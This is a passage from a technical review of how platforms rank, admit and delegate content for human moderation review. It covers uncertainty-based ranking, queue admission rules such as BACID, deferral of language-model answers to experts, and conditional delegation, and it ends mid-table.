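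An error that a reviewer cannot correct isn't worth reviewing, however likely it is. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tests this idea on a model's wrong answers, not on moderation. It compares two ways of ranking answers for review. One uses only the risk that an answer is wrong, and the other multiplies that risk by how fixable and how consequential the error is. With room to review 20% of answers, both rankings caught nearly the same share of wrong ones. But on a measure that also reflects whether review repairs the error, the combined ranking scored 0.72 and the risk-only ranking scored 0.88 (lower is better). The researchers had injected the errors themselves, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a real queue.

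### A benchmark on Wikipedia and news comments

Kivlichan and colleagues tested two ways to fill the review slots. One sends reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The other sends those with the highest uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks when the toxicity score *p* is 0.5. They trained their models on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on other comments from the same source. To test the models under distribution shift, they also used one million comments from CivilComments, posted on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, almost four times the rate in the news comments.

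All five methods started from BERT, an older language model. The first used BERT's score directly. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, averaged ten scores for each comment, with different random parts of the network switched off each time. The third, a deep ensemble, averaged the scores of ten separately trained models. The fourth, SNGP, modified the network to improve its estimates of uncertainty, and the fifth was an ensemble of SNGP models. The researchers trained one version of each method with an ordinary loss and another with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy comments.

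The table gives results for the simplest method before any review. AUROC is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one.

| | Wikipedia comments | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary loss | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy, focal loss | 94.8% | 97.95% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | about 90.4% | about 97.5% |
| AUROC, ordinary loss | 0.973 | 0.780 |
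| AUROC, focal loss | 0.973 | 0.801 |

Accuracy rose on the news comments, although the model had become much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. With the ordinary loss, it was less accurate than a model that never flags anything. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer to judge the whole system by its AUROC after a reviewer has corrected the selected comments.

The researchers simulated a perfect reviewer who saw between 0.1% and 20% of comments. Sending the most uncertain comments gave an AUROC about 0.01 higher at every capacity on both collections. On the Wikipedia comments, this change of ranking helped more than any change of model. They also report that it raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. By the formula above, a 30-point gain would add 0.3 percentage points to accuracy if reviewers saw 1% of comments, and 3 points if they saw 10%.

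That advantage in efficiency did not hold at every capacity. On the Wikipedia comments, the uncertainty ranking found more of the model's errors until reviewers saw somewhere between 10% and 15% of comments, after which the toxicity ranking found more. On the news comments, the toxicity ranking began to find more at only about 2% with the ordinary loss. With focal loss, it matched the uncertainty ranking there but did not surpass it.

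A calibrated model would not have produced this crossover. If both kinds of error are equally bad and all reviews take equally long, *g* is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which ranks items in the same order as *p*(1 − *p*). The uncertainty ranking would then find the most errors at any capacity. When the toxicity ranking finds more, the model must be overconfident about some of the comments it flags. This fits Kivlichan and colleagues' explanation that the models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so reviewers who worked down from the highest scores eventually reached many false flags.

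Monte Carlo dropout sometimes had the highest review efficiency, but it never produced the system with the highest AUROC, because its predictions on the unreviewed comments were weaker. The best systems used ensembles trained with focal loss.

### What happens to the items nobody reviews

Neither ranking accounts for unequal error costs or for what the platform does with unreviewed items. The table shows the loss that a perfect reviewer avoids, using the same invented costs of 1 and 4. In the middle column, the model decides whether to remove or keep unreviewed items. In the last column, only a person may remove an item, so all unreviewed items stay up.

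| Score | Model decides the rest | The rest stays up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.80 |

If the model decides the items that nobody reviews, reviewers should start with items that score near 0.2, where removing and keeping are equally bad. An item that scores 0.95 comes last, because the model would remove it anyway and would probably be right. If unreviewed items stay up instead, reviewing an item avoids a loss of *pM*, so reviewers should start with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mixture of toxic and uncertain items when removal needs a moderator's approval. By this arithmetic, the uncertain items would be worth including only if their labels improved the model.

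In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which people make every removal decision. Trained native speakers had labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and on average 0.29% of tweets in the eight languages studied were hateful. No cut-off on the detection models' scores gave both high precision and high recall, so automatic removal would have worked badly. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. These averages imply that roughly one in 22 tweets in that group would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall.

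The simulation ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness combined with early engagement, meaning likes, replies and reposts. This follows from the same formula if the damage from a missed harm grows with a tweet's audience. The simulation assumed that three moderators checked each tweet and that each moderator checked 100 tweets an hour. With the staffing the platform reported in 2023, review prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets in six languages. With one moderator per tweet, the same staff could check three times as many tweets but would make more mistakes.

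That result is probably optimistic because Tonneau and colleagues used engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure how much engagement review prevented. A real platform can prevent only later interactions. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats uncertainty about future views as central to scheduling reviews.

The simulated benefits also varied widely by language. Reported staffing reduced exposure meaningfully in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. A large reduction would have taken about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic, partly because Arabic has more tweets and partly because the models detect hate less well in it. A platform that minimised total exposure would hire wherever the next reviewer prevented the most exposure.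 If that rule kept favouring languages with better models, speakers of other languages would get less protection because the platform's tools work badly for them. Setting a minimum level of protection for each language would prevent this but leave more total exposure for the same money.

### Finding most of the harmful items at least cost

A platform can also decide how many harmful items it wants to find, then try to find them with as few reviews as possible. Lawyers face this problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. Their method, technology-assisted review, trains a model on the documents that people have already read and uses it to choose which ones they read next.

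*TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) tested the method on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and cyberbullying on ASKfm, a question-and-answer site. Each run began with one harmful and one harmless example. The researchers trained a simple model on these and used it to score the remaining comments. Reviewers then labelled the next batch of 100 or 200, and the model was retrained. The researchers compared filling each batch at random, with the highest-scoring comments, and with the comments the model was most uncertain about.

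The target was 80% recall. The table shows the average number of comments reviewers would have to read to reach it for four kinds of attack in Wikipedia comments. This number includes the comments labelled during training and any more that reviewers would have to read from the top of the final ranking. Each average covers 20 repetitions, with comments labelled in batches of 100.

| Comments labelled in training | Random batches | Highest scores | Most uncertain |
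|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 52,948 | 60,752 | 52,210 |
| 1,002 | 49,011 | 52,931 | 39,880 |
| 2,002 | 47,805 | 46,673 | 29,387 |
| 8,002 | 47,106 | 25,950 | 21,144 |

Without any model, reviewers would read 92,590 comments. Choosing the most uncertain ones reduced this to 21,144, 55% fewer than when the model was trained on random batches. On ASKfm, the equivalent saving was 28%, and choosing the highest-scoring comments worked about as well as choosing the most uncertain ones. Yang and colleagues explain that when attacks are fairly common, the highest-scoring comments resemble each other, so the model learns little from them. When attacks are rare, even the highest scores are uncertain, so both methods choose similar comments.

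Choosing the highest scores often leads to a higher cost than random selection in the first few batches. On Wikipedia, the cost was about 15% higher after 202 labels. A platform that judged the method by its early results might therefore abandon it too soon. Reviews can also improve the model over time, but *g* leaves out this benefit because it counts only the loss avoided on the reviewed item.

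A recall target doesn't limit how many reviews it takes to find the last few harmful items. If the final 1,000 reviews turn up ten mild insults, each one took 100 reviews to find. The target also treats all harmful items alike, so a system could reach 80% recall and still miss the worst threats. If the platform instead weighed review time against the harm avoided, it would stop once further reviews avoided too little harm to justify the time, whatever recall it had reached.

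The task was also easier in the experiments than it would be on a live platform. All the comments were available from the start, every review counted as the same amount of work, and the researchers knew the true recall. A platform would have to estimate recall from a random sample, which takes many extra reviews when violations are rare.

### What moderators want from a queue

All these methods assume that someone has already decided what the reviews are for. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators, who look after more than 400 communities. Reddit gives them a queue of posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have caught. Of the 106 who used the queue, 56 said they worked through it in order at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items to deal with trouble as it happened,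 and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer. Some put severe cases first, while others cleared the easy ones before the difficult ones.

They also disagreed about whether to begin with user reports or with filtered posts. One moderator advised newcomers to take the reports first but personally started with a queue that included filtered posts. Part of this disagreement is about how much each kind of error matters. Reported posts are usually still visible, so reviewing one avoids an expected loss of *pM*. A filter may have hidden a harmless post, so reviewing a filtered post avoids (1 − *p*)*W*. Suppose one post of each kind has a score of *p* = 0.3. With the invented values *M* = 4 and *W* = 1, reviewing the reported post avoids 1.2 and reviewing the filtered one avoids 0.7, so the report comes first. If *M* and *W* are both 1, the reported post's figure falls to 0.3 and the filtered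 post comes first.

Weighting some errors more heavily than others can't capture every aim. Under a fixed budget, an item whose *g*/*t* stays below the cutoff never gets reviewed, even if its author has been waiting for weeks. Reviewing the oldest items first prevents this, but it uses time that could have prevented more harm on other items. A platform could reserve some slots for the items that have waited longest, with the number depending on how much it values a timely answer for everyone.

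A shared ranking can also waste moderators' time. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Modeling the Modqueue*, simulated a team reviewing 100 reports in the same order, with each moderator opening the first or second unfinished one. Ten moderators took an average of 208 time units to finish, but 50 would have been enough without duplicated work. Each opened about 60 reports and completed ten. All the moderators worked at once in the simulation, which probably exaggerates the problem. In the survey, about three-quarters of moderators had handled the same report as a colleague, but most of those said it happened rarely or occasionally. Assigning each report to one moderator would avoid the duplication without changing which reports come first.

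The simulation also measured how many toxic reports moderators saw in a row. Half the reports were toxic, in random positions, and the longest run averaged about five. A ranking by toxicity would put all 50 toxic reports together. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan suggest alternating them with other reports. If the team reviews the whole selection in one shift, alternating doesn't change which reports get reviewed, although some toxic ones will stay up a little longer.

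## Admitting items to a congested review queue

The ranking in the previous section assumed that every item was already waiting. On a real platform, items arrive all day, reviewers log in and out, and an item can keep doing harm while it waits. Sending an item to review can also delay the items behind it, so the platform should check the queue before adding to it.

### How Facebook managed its queues

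Facebook measured delay by turnaround time, which runs from when an item enters a queue until someone makes a final decision on it. Makhijani and colleagues explain that they could not calculate this with standard queueing formulas because those assume steady arrivals, staffing that matches demand and a known harm from waiting. None of these assumptions held at Facebook, where the harm depended on future views and on the item's severity, which nobody knew until the review.

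The QUEST simulator replays past items with their recorded review times and views, along with the reviewers' logins and skills. Items can move between queues or return to the same queue, for example when a video needs to be checked again later. Managers can see what a change would have done before they make it.

In one example, managers consider moving a queue to reviewers in Texas. The number of reviewer hours stays at 1,660, but the share of that time spent on reviews rises from 96.4% to 99.6%. Average turnaround rises from 189 seconds to 1,343, or from about three minutes to 22. The reviewers had little spare time to begin with, and the change removes most of it, so they can no longer catch up after a burst of arrivals. (In the simplest textbook queue, the same change would make the average wait about nine times as long.)

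QUEST can also compare ways of ordering a queue. One measure, review value, estimates the bad experiences that a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. It depends on predicted views, severity and review time, much like the loss avoided per minute in the previous section. The system can reorder the queue as predicted views change.

For reports that need a quick answer, the researchers tested a different priority:

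probability that the report will escalate + α × (a function that grows with time waited).

When α is small, urgent reports get faster decisions. When it is large, fewer reports of any kind miss their deadline.

The best ordering can also depend on staffing. Makhijani and colleagues simulated 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C, with most of the valuable reviews in A and C. They compared a policy where reviewers worked through the groups in strict order with one where reviewers spent 60% of their time on A and C combined and 40% on B. Strict order produced more review value when capacity was low, because reviewers spent most of their time on A. With more reviewers, the split did better because reviewers also reached C. The published charts omit the scale, so the size of these differences is unknown.

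### Calibrating several classifiers

A queue ordered by severity needs comparable scores, but a 0.7 from a nudity classifier may not mean the same as a 0.7 from a hate-speech classifier. Lykouris and Weng describe a system, reported in 2022 by Vashist Avadhanula and colleagues, that treats calibrating these scores as a bandit problem, meaning it learns from the results of its choices while it makes them. Avadhanula and colleagues said Meta had deployed the system at scale.

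The system divides each classifier's scores into ranges and learns a multiplier for each range from the severity that reviewers find. It then gives each item its highest rescaled score. Suppose the multipliers for those two scores of 0.7 are 0.5 and 1.2 (invented figures). The rescaled scores are 0.35 and 0.84, so the item gets 0.84. To learn about classifiers with few reviewed items, the system adds a margin for uncertainty to each multiplier. If a new scam classifier gives another item 0.4, with a multiplier of 1 and a margin of 1.5, that item scores 1.0 and goes ahead of the first.

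A second version keeps all available items in a pool and, whenever a reviewer becomes free, picks the item whose predicted future views multiplied by estimated severity is changing fastest. An item that is spreading quickly can therefore overtake one that has already lost most of its audience.

*Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (Garcelon, Avadhanula and colleagues, 2021) studies a related problem in which several classifiers estimate the same severity with different biases and amounts of noise. The paper derives a weight for each classifier that is proportional to how strongly it responds to severity, divided by the square of its noise. If two classifiers respond equally strongly but one is twice as noisy, the noisier one gets a quarter of the other's weight.

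Learning these weights from reviewed items can be misleading. An item may have reached a reviewer because a classifier scored it too high, so overestimates are too common among reviewed items. In the more general version of their problem, Garcelon and colleagues therefore calibrate only on items chosen for review at random.

### A model of items that wait

Lykouris and Weng model this kind of moderation system mathematically. Each item has a type, which represents all the information the classifier has about it, and a true cost for every period it stays up. The cost is positive if the item is harmful and negative if removing it would be a loss to users. Items of the same type can have different costs. For example, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a threat to a referee from a complaint about one, and more training data would only show how common each is.

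Reviewers are assumed to see the true cost. Each item has a lifetime, after which nobody looks at it. In each period, the platform classifies any new item, decides whether to admit it to the review queue, and schedules one waiting item for review. The chance that the review finishes in that period depends on how many reviewers are working and how long such items take to review.

The platform should take down items of a type if the type's average cost is positive, and otherwise leave them up. Let *r* be the expected loss per period from that choice, and ℓ the item's lifetime. The total expected loss from an unreviewed item is *r*ℓ. If a reviewer decides the item after *d* periods, the expected loss is *rd*, or *r*ℓ if *d* exceeds ℓ.

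### Two problems with fixed thresholds

A platform with two fixed thresholds sends an item to review when the item's average predicted harm falls between them. Lykouris and Weng point out that this works well if the costs of every item type follow a bell curve of the same width. The method can fail badly when some types vary more than others, as in this invented example.

| Kind of item | True cost per hour | Average | Best automatic decision | Expected loss per hour |
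|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults between friends | +0.3 for half, −0.1 for half | +0.1 | Remove | 0.05 |
| Violent song lyrics | +4 for 10%, −1 for 90% | −0.5 | Keep | 0.40 |

If the platform reviews everything with an average between −0.2 and 0.2, it reviews the insults and leaves up all the lyrics. But reviewing the lyrics avoids eight times as much loss per hour as reviewing the insults, because a few of the lyrics are real threats.

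The other problem is that load varies. Suppose reviewers can handle 60 items an hour, and fixed thresholds send them 60 an hour on average (these numbers are also invented). During a football final, 120 arrive per hour for three hours, and the backlog reaches 180 items, or three hours of work. At four in the morning, only 20 arrive per hour, so the reviewers are idle two-thirds of the time, although they could be checking items just outside the thresholds.

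### The admission rule

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule called BACID, for balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay. "Idiosyncrasy" is their word for the differences between items of the same type. The platform admits an item when

β*r*ℓ ≥ *Q*,

where *Q* is the number of items of that type already waiting and β is a weight that converts expected loss into places in the queue.

As an invented example, suppose leaving an item to the model loses 0.2 an hour over a lifetime of 24 hours, for a total of 4.8, and the weight is 5. The total times the weight is 24, so the platform admits the item if no more than 24 similar ones are waiting. With the same weight, it admits an item that loses only 0.02 an hour over 24 hours if no more than two are waiting, and one that loses 0.2 an hour over three hours if no more than three are waiting.

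The queue length sets the expected loss an item needs for admission, as the price of reviewer time did in the previous section. This threshold rises as the queue grows after reviewers go home, and falls as the queue shrinks after they return. The rule does not require forecasts of arrivals or staffing.

Whether a weight of 5 is sensible depends on how quickly reviewers work. If they finish ten of these items an hour, an item that arrives behind 24 others waits about 2.4 hours, and review still avoids 90% of the loss. If they finish one an hour, the decision comes after 24 hours, when it is useless. Lykouris and Weng allow at most one finished review per period, so their weight is much smaller. It is 1/√(*K*ℓ), which is at most 1, where *K* is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime.

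For scheduling, the rule multiplies the number of waiting items of each type by how fast a reviewer can handle them. Reviewers take the oldest item of the type with the highest product.

### How far the rule can fall short

Lykouris and Weng compare the rule's loss with that of an ideal planner who gets every admitted item reviewed immediately. The planner can't use tonight's reviewers for items that arrived and lost their audience this morning, so within stretches of at most *w* periods, the review time its admitted items need can't exceed the time available. Average regret is the rule's extra loss per period compared with this planner.

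The weight pulls two parts of that regret in opposite directions. Items that the platform turns away add at most *w*/β to the average regret. Waiting adds at most an amount proportional to *K*βℓ, because the admission rule caps each type's queue at about βℓ items. With the weight above, the total is at most about

*w*√(*K*ℓ) + *K*,

leaving out constants. The regret from letting the model decide everything, or from sending everything to review, can grow in proportion to ℓ itself. A fixed threshold can do as badly as the model alone, because every arriving item might fall just outside it. If lifetimes become 100 times as long, the worst case for these policies becomes about 100 times as bad, and the main term for BACID only ten times.

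No fixed policy based on queue length can improve on the square root in general. Lykouris and Weng prove this with a single type of item that arrives in half of all periods, on average, and a reviewer who finishes a waiting item with probability one-half per period. Suppose each unreviewed item loses 1 per period over a lifetime of 100 periods. Their formula gives these minimum losses for different caps on the queue:

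| Longest queue allowed | Minimum average loss per period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 12.6 |

With a cap of 1, the platform turns away many items and the reviewer often has nothing to do. With a cap of 50, the reviewer usually has work, but items wait too long. BACID's weight would be 0.1, so it would admit an item when up to ten were waiting, a limit close to the best cap.

### Simulated queues

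Lykouris and Weng tested BACID over 500,000 simulated periods with two types of item. One was usually harmless, with an average cost of −1, and the other was borderline, with an average cost of 0.1. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two for 1,000, in a repeating cycle. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. The five other policies had much higher regret, which generally grew in proportion to the items' lifetime.

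Two of the rivals show why. One admitted every borderline item. An average of 0.40 arrived per period, but reviewers could finish only 0.38, so the backlog kept growing until they were reviewing items that nobody read any more. The other adjusted admissions using the arrival rates and staffing levels, but not the actual queue. It probably failed because it was set to use all the available review capacity, leaving none to clear a backlog that built up by chance. A platform that changes its thresholds by time of day could have the same problem.

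The simulation did not compare Lykouris and Weng's rule with a system that reorders its queue by predicted harm, as Facebook's could. In such a queue, admitting a minor item does little damage because it goes to the bottom and delays nothing more important. The rule may therefore add less to such a system than to one that reviews items of each type in order of arrival.

### Learning only from reviewed items

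The analysis so far assumes that the platform knows how costs vary within each type. In practice it has to learn this from reviews, and it learns nothing about items that reviewers never see, a problem known as selective labels.

A standard remedy is optimism, where the platform uses the highest value of *r* that is still plausible given the data. This makes it tend to admit unfamiliar items. If reviews show that *r* is lower, the estimate falls and the platform admits fewer of them.

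Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the platform has no data on videos. Texts have much longer lifetimes, so the admission rule allows a longer queue of them. With the settings in their simulation, about 35 texts can wait but only about seven videos, even under the most optimistic estimate for videos. Texts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, so their queue stays longer, and reviewers always take the next item from it and never reach a video. The platform's estimate of the average harm of a video stays at zero, and the platform leaves all videos up by default.

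Optimism fails because it accounts only for a review's effect on the item reviewed, and not for the label's value in later decisions. By that measure, reviewing another text is a better use of time than reviewing a video. But by Lykouris and Weng's formula, about 100 reviewed videos would be enough to establish that videos should be removed, and about 38,000 arrive during the simulation.

One solution is a small extra queue for gathering labels. A new item can enter it if the platform can't yet tell whether items of that type should stay up or come down. The queue holds one item at a time, and reviewers always take that item first. The platform stops collecting labels for a type once the plausible range for its average cost lies clearly on one side of zero, or close enough to zero that the choice hardly matters. The number of items sent through this queue grows only with the logarithm of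 the number of periods, so the queue takes up a shrinking share of reviewers' time.

Over 100,000 simulated periods, the optimistic rule reviewed no videos. The rule with the extra queue soon learned that most videos were harmful, and had lower regret. Its advantage was small when videos had very short lifetimes, because leaving one up then did little harm. The advantage disappeared when videos lasted nearly as long as texts, because the optimistic rule then reviewed some videos too.

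Lykouris and Weng also consider the case of too many types to treat separately. If almost every item has its own type, there are never any similar items waiting, and the rule admits nearly everything. Their last version instead counts all waiting items that take about as long to review as the new one. It estimates costs from the items' features, so the platform also learns about other types when it reviews one. This version has a weaker guarantee. If lifetimes become 100 times as long, the main term in the worst-case bound becomes about 22 times as large, instead of ten.

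### Language models and busy experts

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to a language model that answers questions and can pass some of them to experts. The model produces 20 answers to each question, and the system counts how many agree with the chosen answer, a type of confidence signal that a later section covers. The model's accuracy at each level of agreement is unknown at first. The system learns it only from deferred questions, after an expert has answered them.

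The system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, each review, and each round that a question waits. It should defer a question when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the combined penalties for the review and the future delay that the extra question causes. It calculates this delay by planning backwards from the last round, so the threshold for deferral depends on both the queue and the time left.

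The main experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. At most eight questions could wait, and the experts finished one with probability 0.35 per round. Under the researchers' formula, the best policy never defers an answer that is more than 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. The same calculation gives a cut-off in the final round of 35% with four questions waiting and 9% with seven.

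Because the true accuracy is unknown, KL-PBD uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible at each level of agreement. If experts have found nine of ten checked answers correct at one level, it treats the accuracy as about 15%, rising to about 68% if they have found 90 of 100 correct. Like Lykouris and Weng's optimism about the value of review, this pessimism about the model is meant to send unfamiliar items to people. KL-PBD doesn't need a separate label queue because at most eight questions wait at a time, so one kind of question can't get stuck behind a long line of another.

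The researchers tested the method with two versions of the Qwen language model on two collections of mathematics problems and one of medical questions. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. On the mathematics problems, treating the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right worked fairly well. On the medical questions, agreement predicted accuracy poorly. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. Trusting the agreement score on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much regret as using a less cautious variant of KL-PBD, which had the lowest regret in all six tests.

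A version that used the average accuracy so far, without any pessimism, could overestimate the model's accuracy at some level early on, stop deferring questions at that level, and never receive the labels that would have corrected the estimate. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts were slow, but about as well when experts answered every question before the next one arrived.

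Saketos and colleagues also use a stricter comparison than Lykouris and Weng. Their ideal policy is given the model's accuracy from the start but faces the same queue, so regret measures only the loss from having to learn. In the worst case, total regret grows roughly with √(*KT*), where *K* is now the number of agreement levels and *T* the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore at most doubles the total, and the average per round falls towards zero. Lykouris and Weng's average regret need not fall to zero, because their ideal planner never has to wait.

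The results are hard to apply to moderation. Each wrong answer in these experiments carries the same one-time penalty, while a harmful post does more damage the longer it stays up. Every question also carries the same penalty for waiting, but a platform would want a higher one for a threat than for spam.

### When reviewers do not see the true cost

Both papers assume that a review reveals the truth. Lykouris and Weng acknowledge this as a limitation and leave imperfect reviewers to future work. The assumption is strong because the true cost in their model depends partly on how many people see an item, which a reviewer cannot know in advance, even if they recognise the item as a threat.

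The model also spreads harm evenly over an item's lifetime. If a post has a 24-hour lifetime but gets 80% of its views in the first three hours, the model counts a three-hour wait as one-eighth of the possible harm instead of four-fifths. A platform that used the rule would admit too many such posts and review them too late. It could instead keep updating the predicted future views, as Facebook's system did, and drop items that no longer have an audience.

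Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the benefit of admission. To account for them, the platform could replace *r* in the rule with *r* − *e*, where *e* is the expected loss per hour that remains after the reviewer's decision. In the earlier example, where *r* was 0.2, if mistakes leave an expected loss of 0.12 an hour, a review avoids only 0.08, and the platform should admit the item when no more than nine similar ones are waiting, instead of 24. If *e* is greater than *r*, it should never admit the item. The original rule may admit too many hard cases, because it gives the most places to types that mix very harmful items with valuable ones, and reviewers may find those types hardest to judge.

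Errors in the labels can do more lasting damage. Suppose 40% of the posts in some dialect are harmful, with a true cost of 1, and the other 60% have a cost of −1. The average is −0.2, so the model should leave such posts up. If reviewers recognise every harmful post but also mistake a third of the harmless ones for abuse, they label 60% as harmful, and the average appears to be +0.2. The model then takes down all these posts. More reviews make the platform more confident in the wrong average, so the label-gathering queue stops accepting the posts.

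Makhijani and colleagues mention CLARA, a system Facebook used to estimate how often reviewers make each kind of mistake and to combine several people's decisions on an item. They also suggest using QUEST to work out when extra reviews of borderline items are worth the time. Those reviews take up places in the same queue. If a fifth of items need three reviews and the rest need one, a team that can do 60 reviews an hour finishes only about 43 items. The queue then grows faster, and the admission rule turns more items away.

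## Conditional delegation, in which people decide beforehand where the model may act

In conditional delegation, people look at the model's decisions before deployment and specify the kinds of item on which it may act. Thresholds, learned deferral and admission rules instead use the model's output or records of past reviews to determine who handles an item. They can fail on a kind of post that the model confidently misjudges and reviewers have rarely seen.

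Lai, Carton and colleagues proposed this arrangement in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) and tested it on toxic comments. Before deployment, a moderator searches the community's comments for a word and reviews the model's decisions on the matching comments. If the decisions look reliable, the moderator lists the word. After deployment, the model's decisions take effect only on comments that contain a listed word. The community can send the other comments to reviewers, run a different model on them or leave them up.

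Each listed word defines a trustworthy region. Lai and colleagues used words because moderators already write keyword rules, but a region could also consist of posts in one language or replies in one kind of thread. The system must be able to tell whether a post falls in the region without knowing whether the post breaks a rule.

### Keyword rules, thresholds and delegation

On Reddit, volunteer moderators use a tool called AutoModerator to delete or report every comment that contains certain words. Conditional delegation uses similar word lists but adds a condition.

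| Method | A comment comes down if |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule | it contains a listed word |
| Threshold | its model score is above the cut-off |
| Conditional delegation | it contains a listed word and the model flags it |

Suppose a football forum lets a model remove only comments that contain the word "clown". A keyword rule would remove both "You're a clown, get off this forum" and "We hired a clown for my son's party". Under conditional delegation, the second comment stays up if the model classifies it as harmless. The model can't remove a threat that doesn't contain "clown", however high the threat's score. A threshold on the score alone would remove a high-scoring threat, along with any harmless comment that the model mistakenly scores above the cut-off.

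"Delegation" sometimes refers to assigning work by a confidence threshold. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a language model splits a question into parts, answers those on which its stated confidence is at least 0.8 and passes the others to a person. The researchers call this subtask delegation, but the model's stated confidence determines who answers each part. Under conditional delegation, people use features of the input to decide which cases the model may handle.

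Requiring the model's agreement makes a keyword rule more precise whenever the model flags a larger share of the harmful comments containing the keyword than of the harmless ones. But the rule then misses harmful comments the model doesn't flag. This invented example compares two words, and its last two columns give the number of harmful comments reported minus the number of harmless ones.

| Word | Harmful / harmless comments | Model flags (harmful / harmless) | Precision, keyword rule | Precision, delegation | Net score, keyword rule | Net score, delegation |
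|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you" | 50 / 950 | 35 / 10 | 5% | 78% | −900 | 25 |
| An insult with few innocent uses | 90 / 10 | 72 / 5 | 90% | 94% | 80 | 67 |

A keyword rule for "you" would be absurd on its own, but the word becomes useful when combined with the model. For the insult, adding the model avoids reporting five harmless comments but misses 18 harmful ones. Delegation is more precise there, but a moderator who values a correct report as much as they dislike a wrong one would do better with the plain keyword rule.

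### Why thresholds can fail on unfamiliar comments

Lai and colleagues begin their case for conditional delegation with distribution shift. A model trained elsewhere may be so unreliable on a community's posts that no cut-off gives adequate precision. But it may still be reliable on some kinds of post, and people may be able to find these by reading its decisions, without a set of correctly labelled comments.

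A region can improve on a threshold only if the model's scores are wrong in different ways for different kinds of post. If every score were the true probability of a violation, taking the highest scores would give the best precision at any coverage. In an invented example, a model gives 300 comments on a new forum a score above a threshold of 0.93. Of these, 100 contain an insult that members use almost only to attack each other, and 90 break the rules. The other 200 contain a swear word that members mostly use about their own team's defending, and only 80 break the rules. The threshold's precision is 170/300, or 57%. Raising it won't improve precision if the scores are distributed in the same way for both words. If the model acts only on comments with the insult, precision is 90%, but the 80 rule-breaking comments with the swear word stay up unless someone else deals with them.

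To see whether this happens with real comments, Lai and colleagues trained a classifier on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. They tested it on 23,000 other Wikipedia comments and 22,000 comments from a collection of Reddit hate speech. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.8 on Wikipedia and 0.6 on Reddit. Even with a threshold of 0.93, its precision on Reddit was 0.58, meaning that 42% of its flags were wrong. The researchers also mention that they once ran a version of the model on a subreddit, and the moderators asked them to switch it off because it reported too many harmless comments.

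This supports the claim that a threshold can fail, although some of the failure may come from differing definitions. The Wikipedia data is about attacks, and the Reddit data is about hate speech. A crude personal insult might count as harmful in the Wikipedia data but not in the Reddit data, so flagging it would be a mistake only by the Reddit standard. A platform has the same problem when it buys a model built around someone else's rules, but writing its own rules into the training data might fix it better than choosing regions.

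### Whether reliable regions exist

Lai and colleagues next used the true labels to look for good keywords. Among words that appeared in at least 100 comments, the ten with the highest precision under delegation all beat the model's overall precision, on both Wikipedia and Reddit. On Wikipedia, delegation was generally more precise than reporting every comment with the same word. On Reddit, the difference was much smaller, and for four slurs, reporting every comment was very precise without the model.

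Some words can be expected to beat the model's overall precision, which is an average over many kinds of comment. Others will look good by luck. If the model flags 20 comments that contain a given word, and its true precision on them is 58%, chance can easily move the measured precision up or down by 11 points. The best of several hundred such words could appear to have a precision of nearly 90%. This is a reason to test keywords on fresh comments after choosing them.

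The more interesting words are ordinary ones that work only in combination with the model. On Wikipedia, "you" had a high net score under delegation because the model was good at distinguishing comments that used it to attack someone from those that didn't. On Reddit, "her" also did well. Few moderators would put either word in an AutoModerator rule. So a trustworthy region doesn't have to consist mostly of harmful posts, as long as the model can separate them from the harmless ones.

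Words suited to delegation were harder to find on Reddit. Lai and colleagues looked at the 15 words that the model relied on most often in each collection. On Wikipedia, most of them had higher precision under delegation than the model had overall. On Reddit, only six did, including "she" and "her". Two slurs accounted for most of the available net score on Reddit, and for these two, delegation did no better than reporting every comment that contained them. A moderator could beat the model on Reddit without using it, by reporting every comment with either slur.

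### The experiment on finding regions

Good keywords are easy to find when the labels are known. Lai and colleagues tested whether people could find them without the labels. They recruited 240 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each participant worked on either Wikipedia or Reddit comments, in one of four conditions, with 30 people recruited for each combination. The researchers excluded six people who got no more than two of four simple test comments right.

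| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Manual rules | The comments only |
| Predictions | The comments and the model's decision on each |
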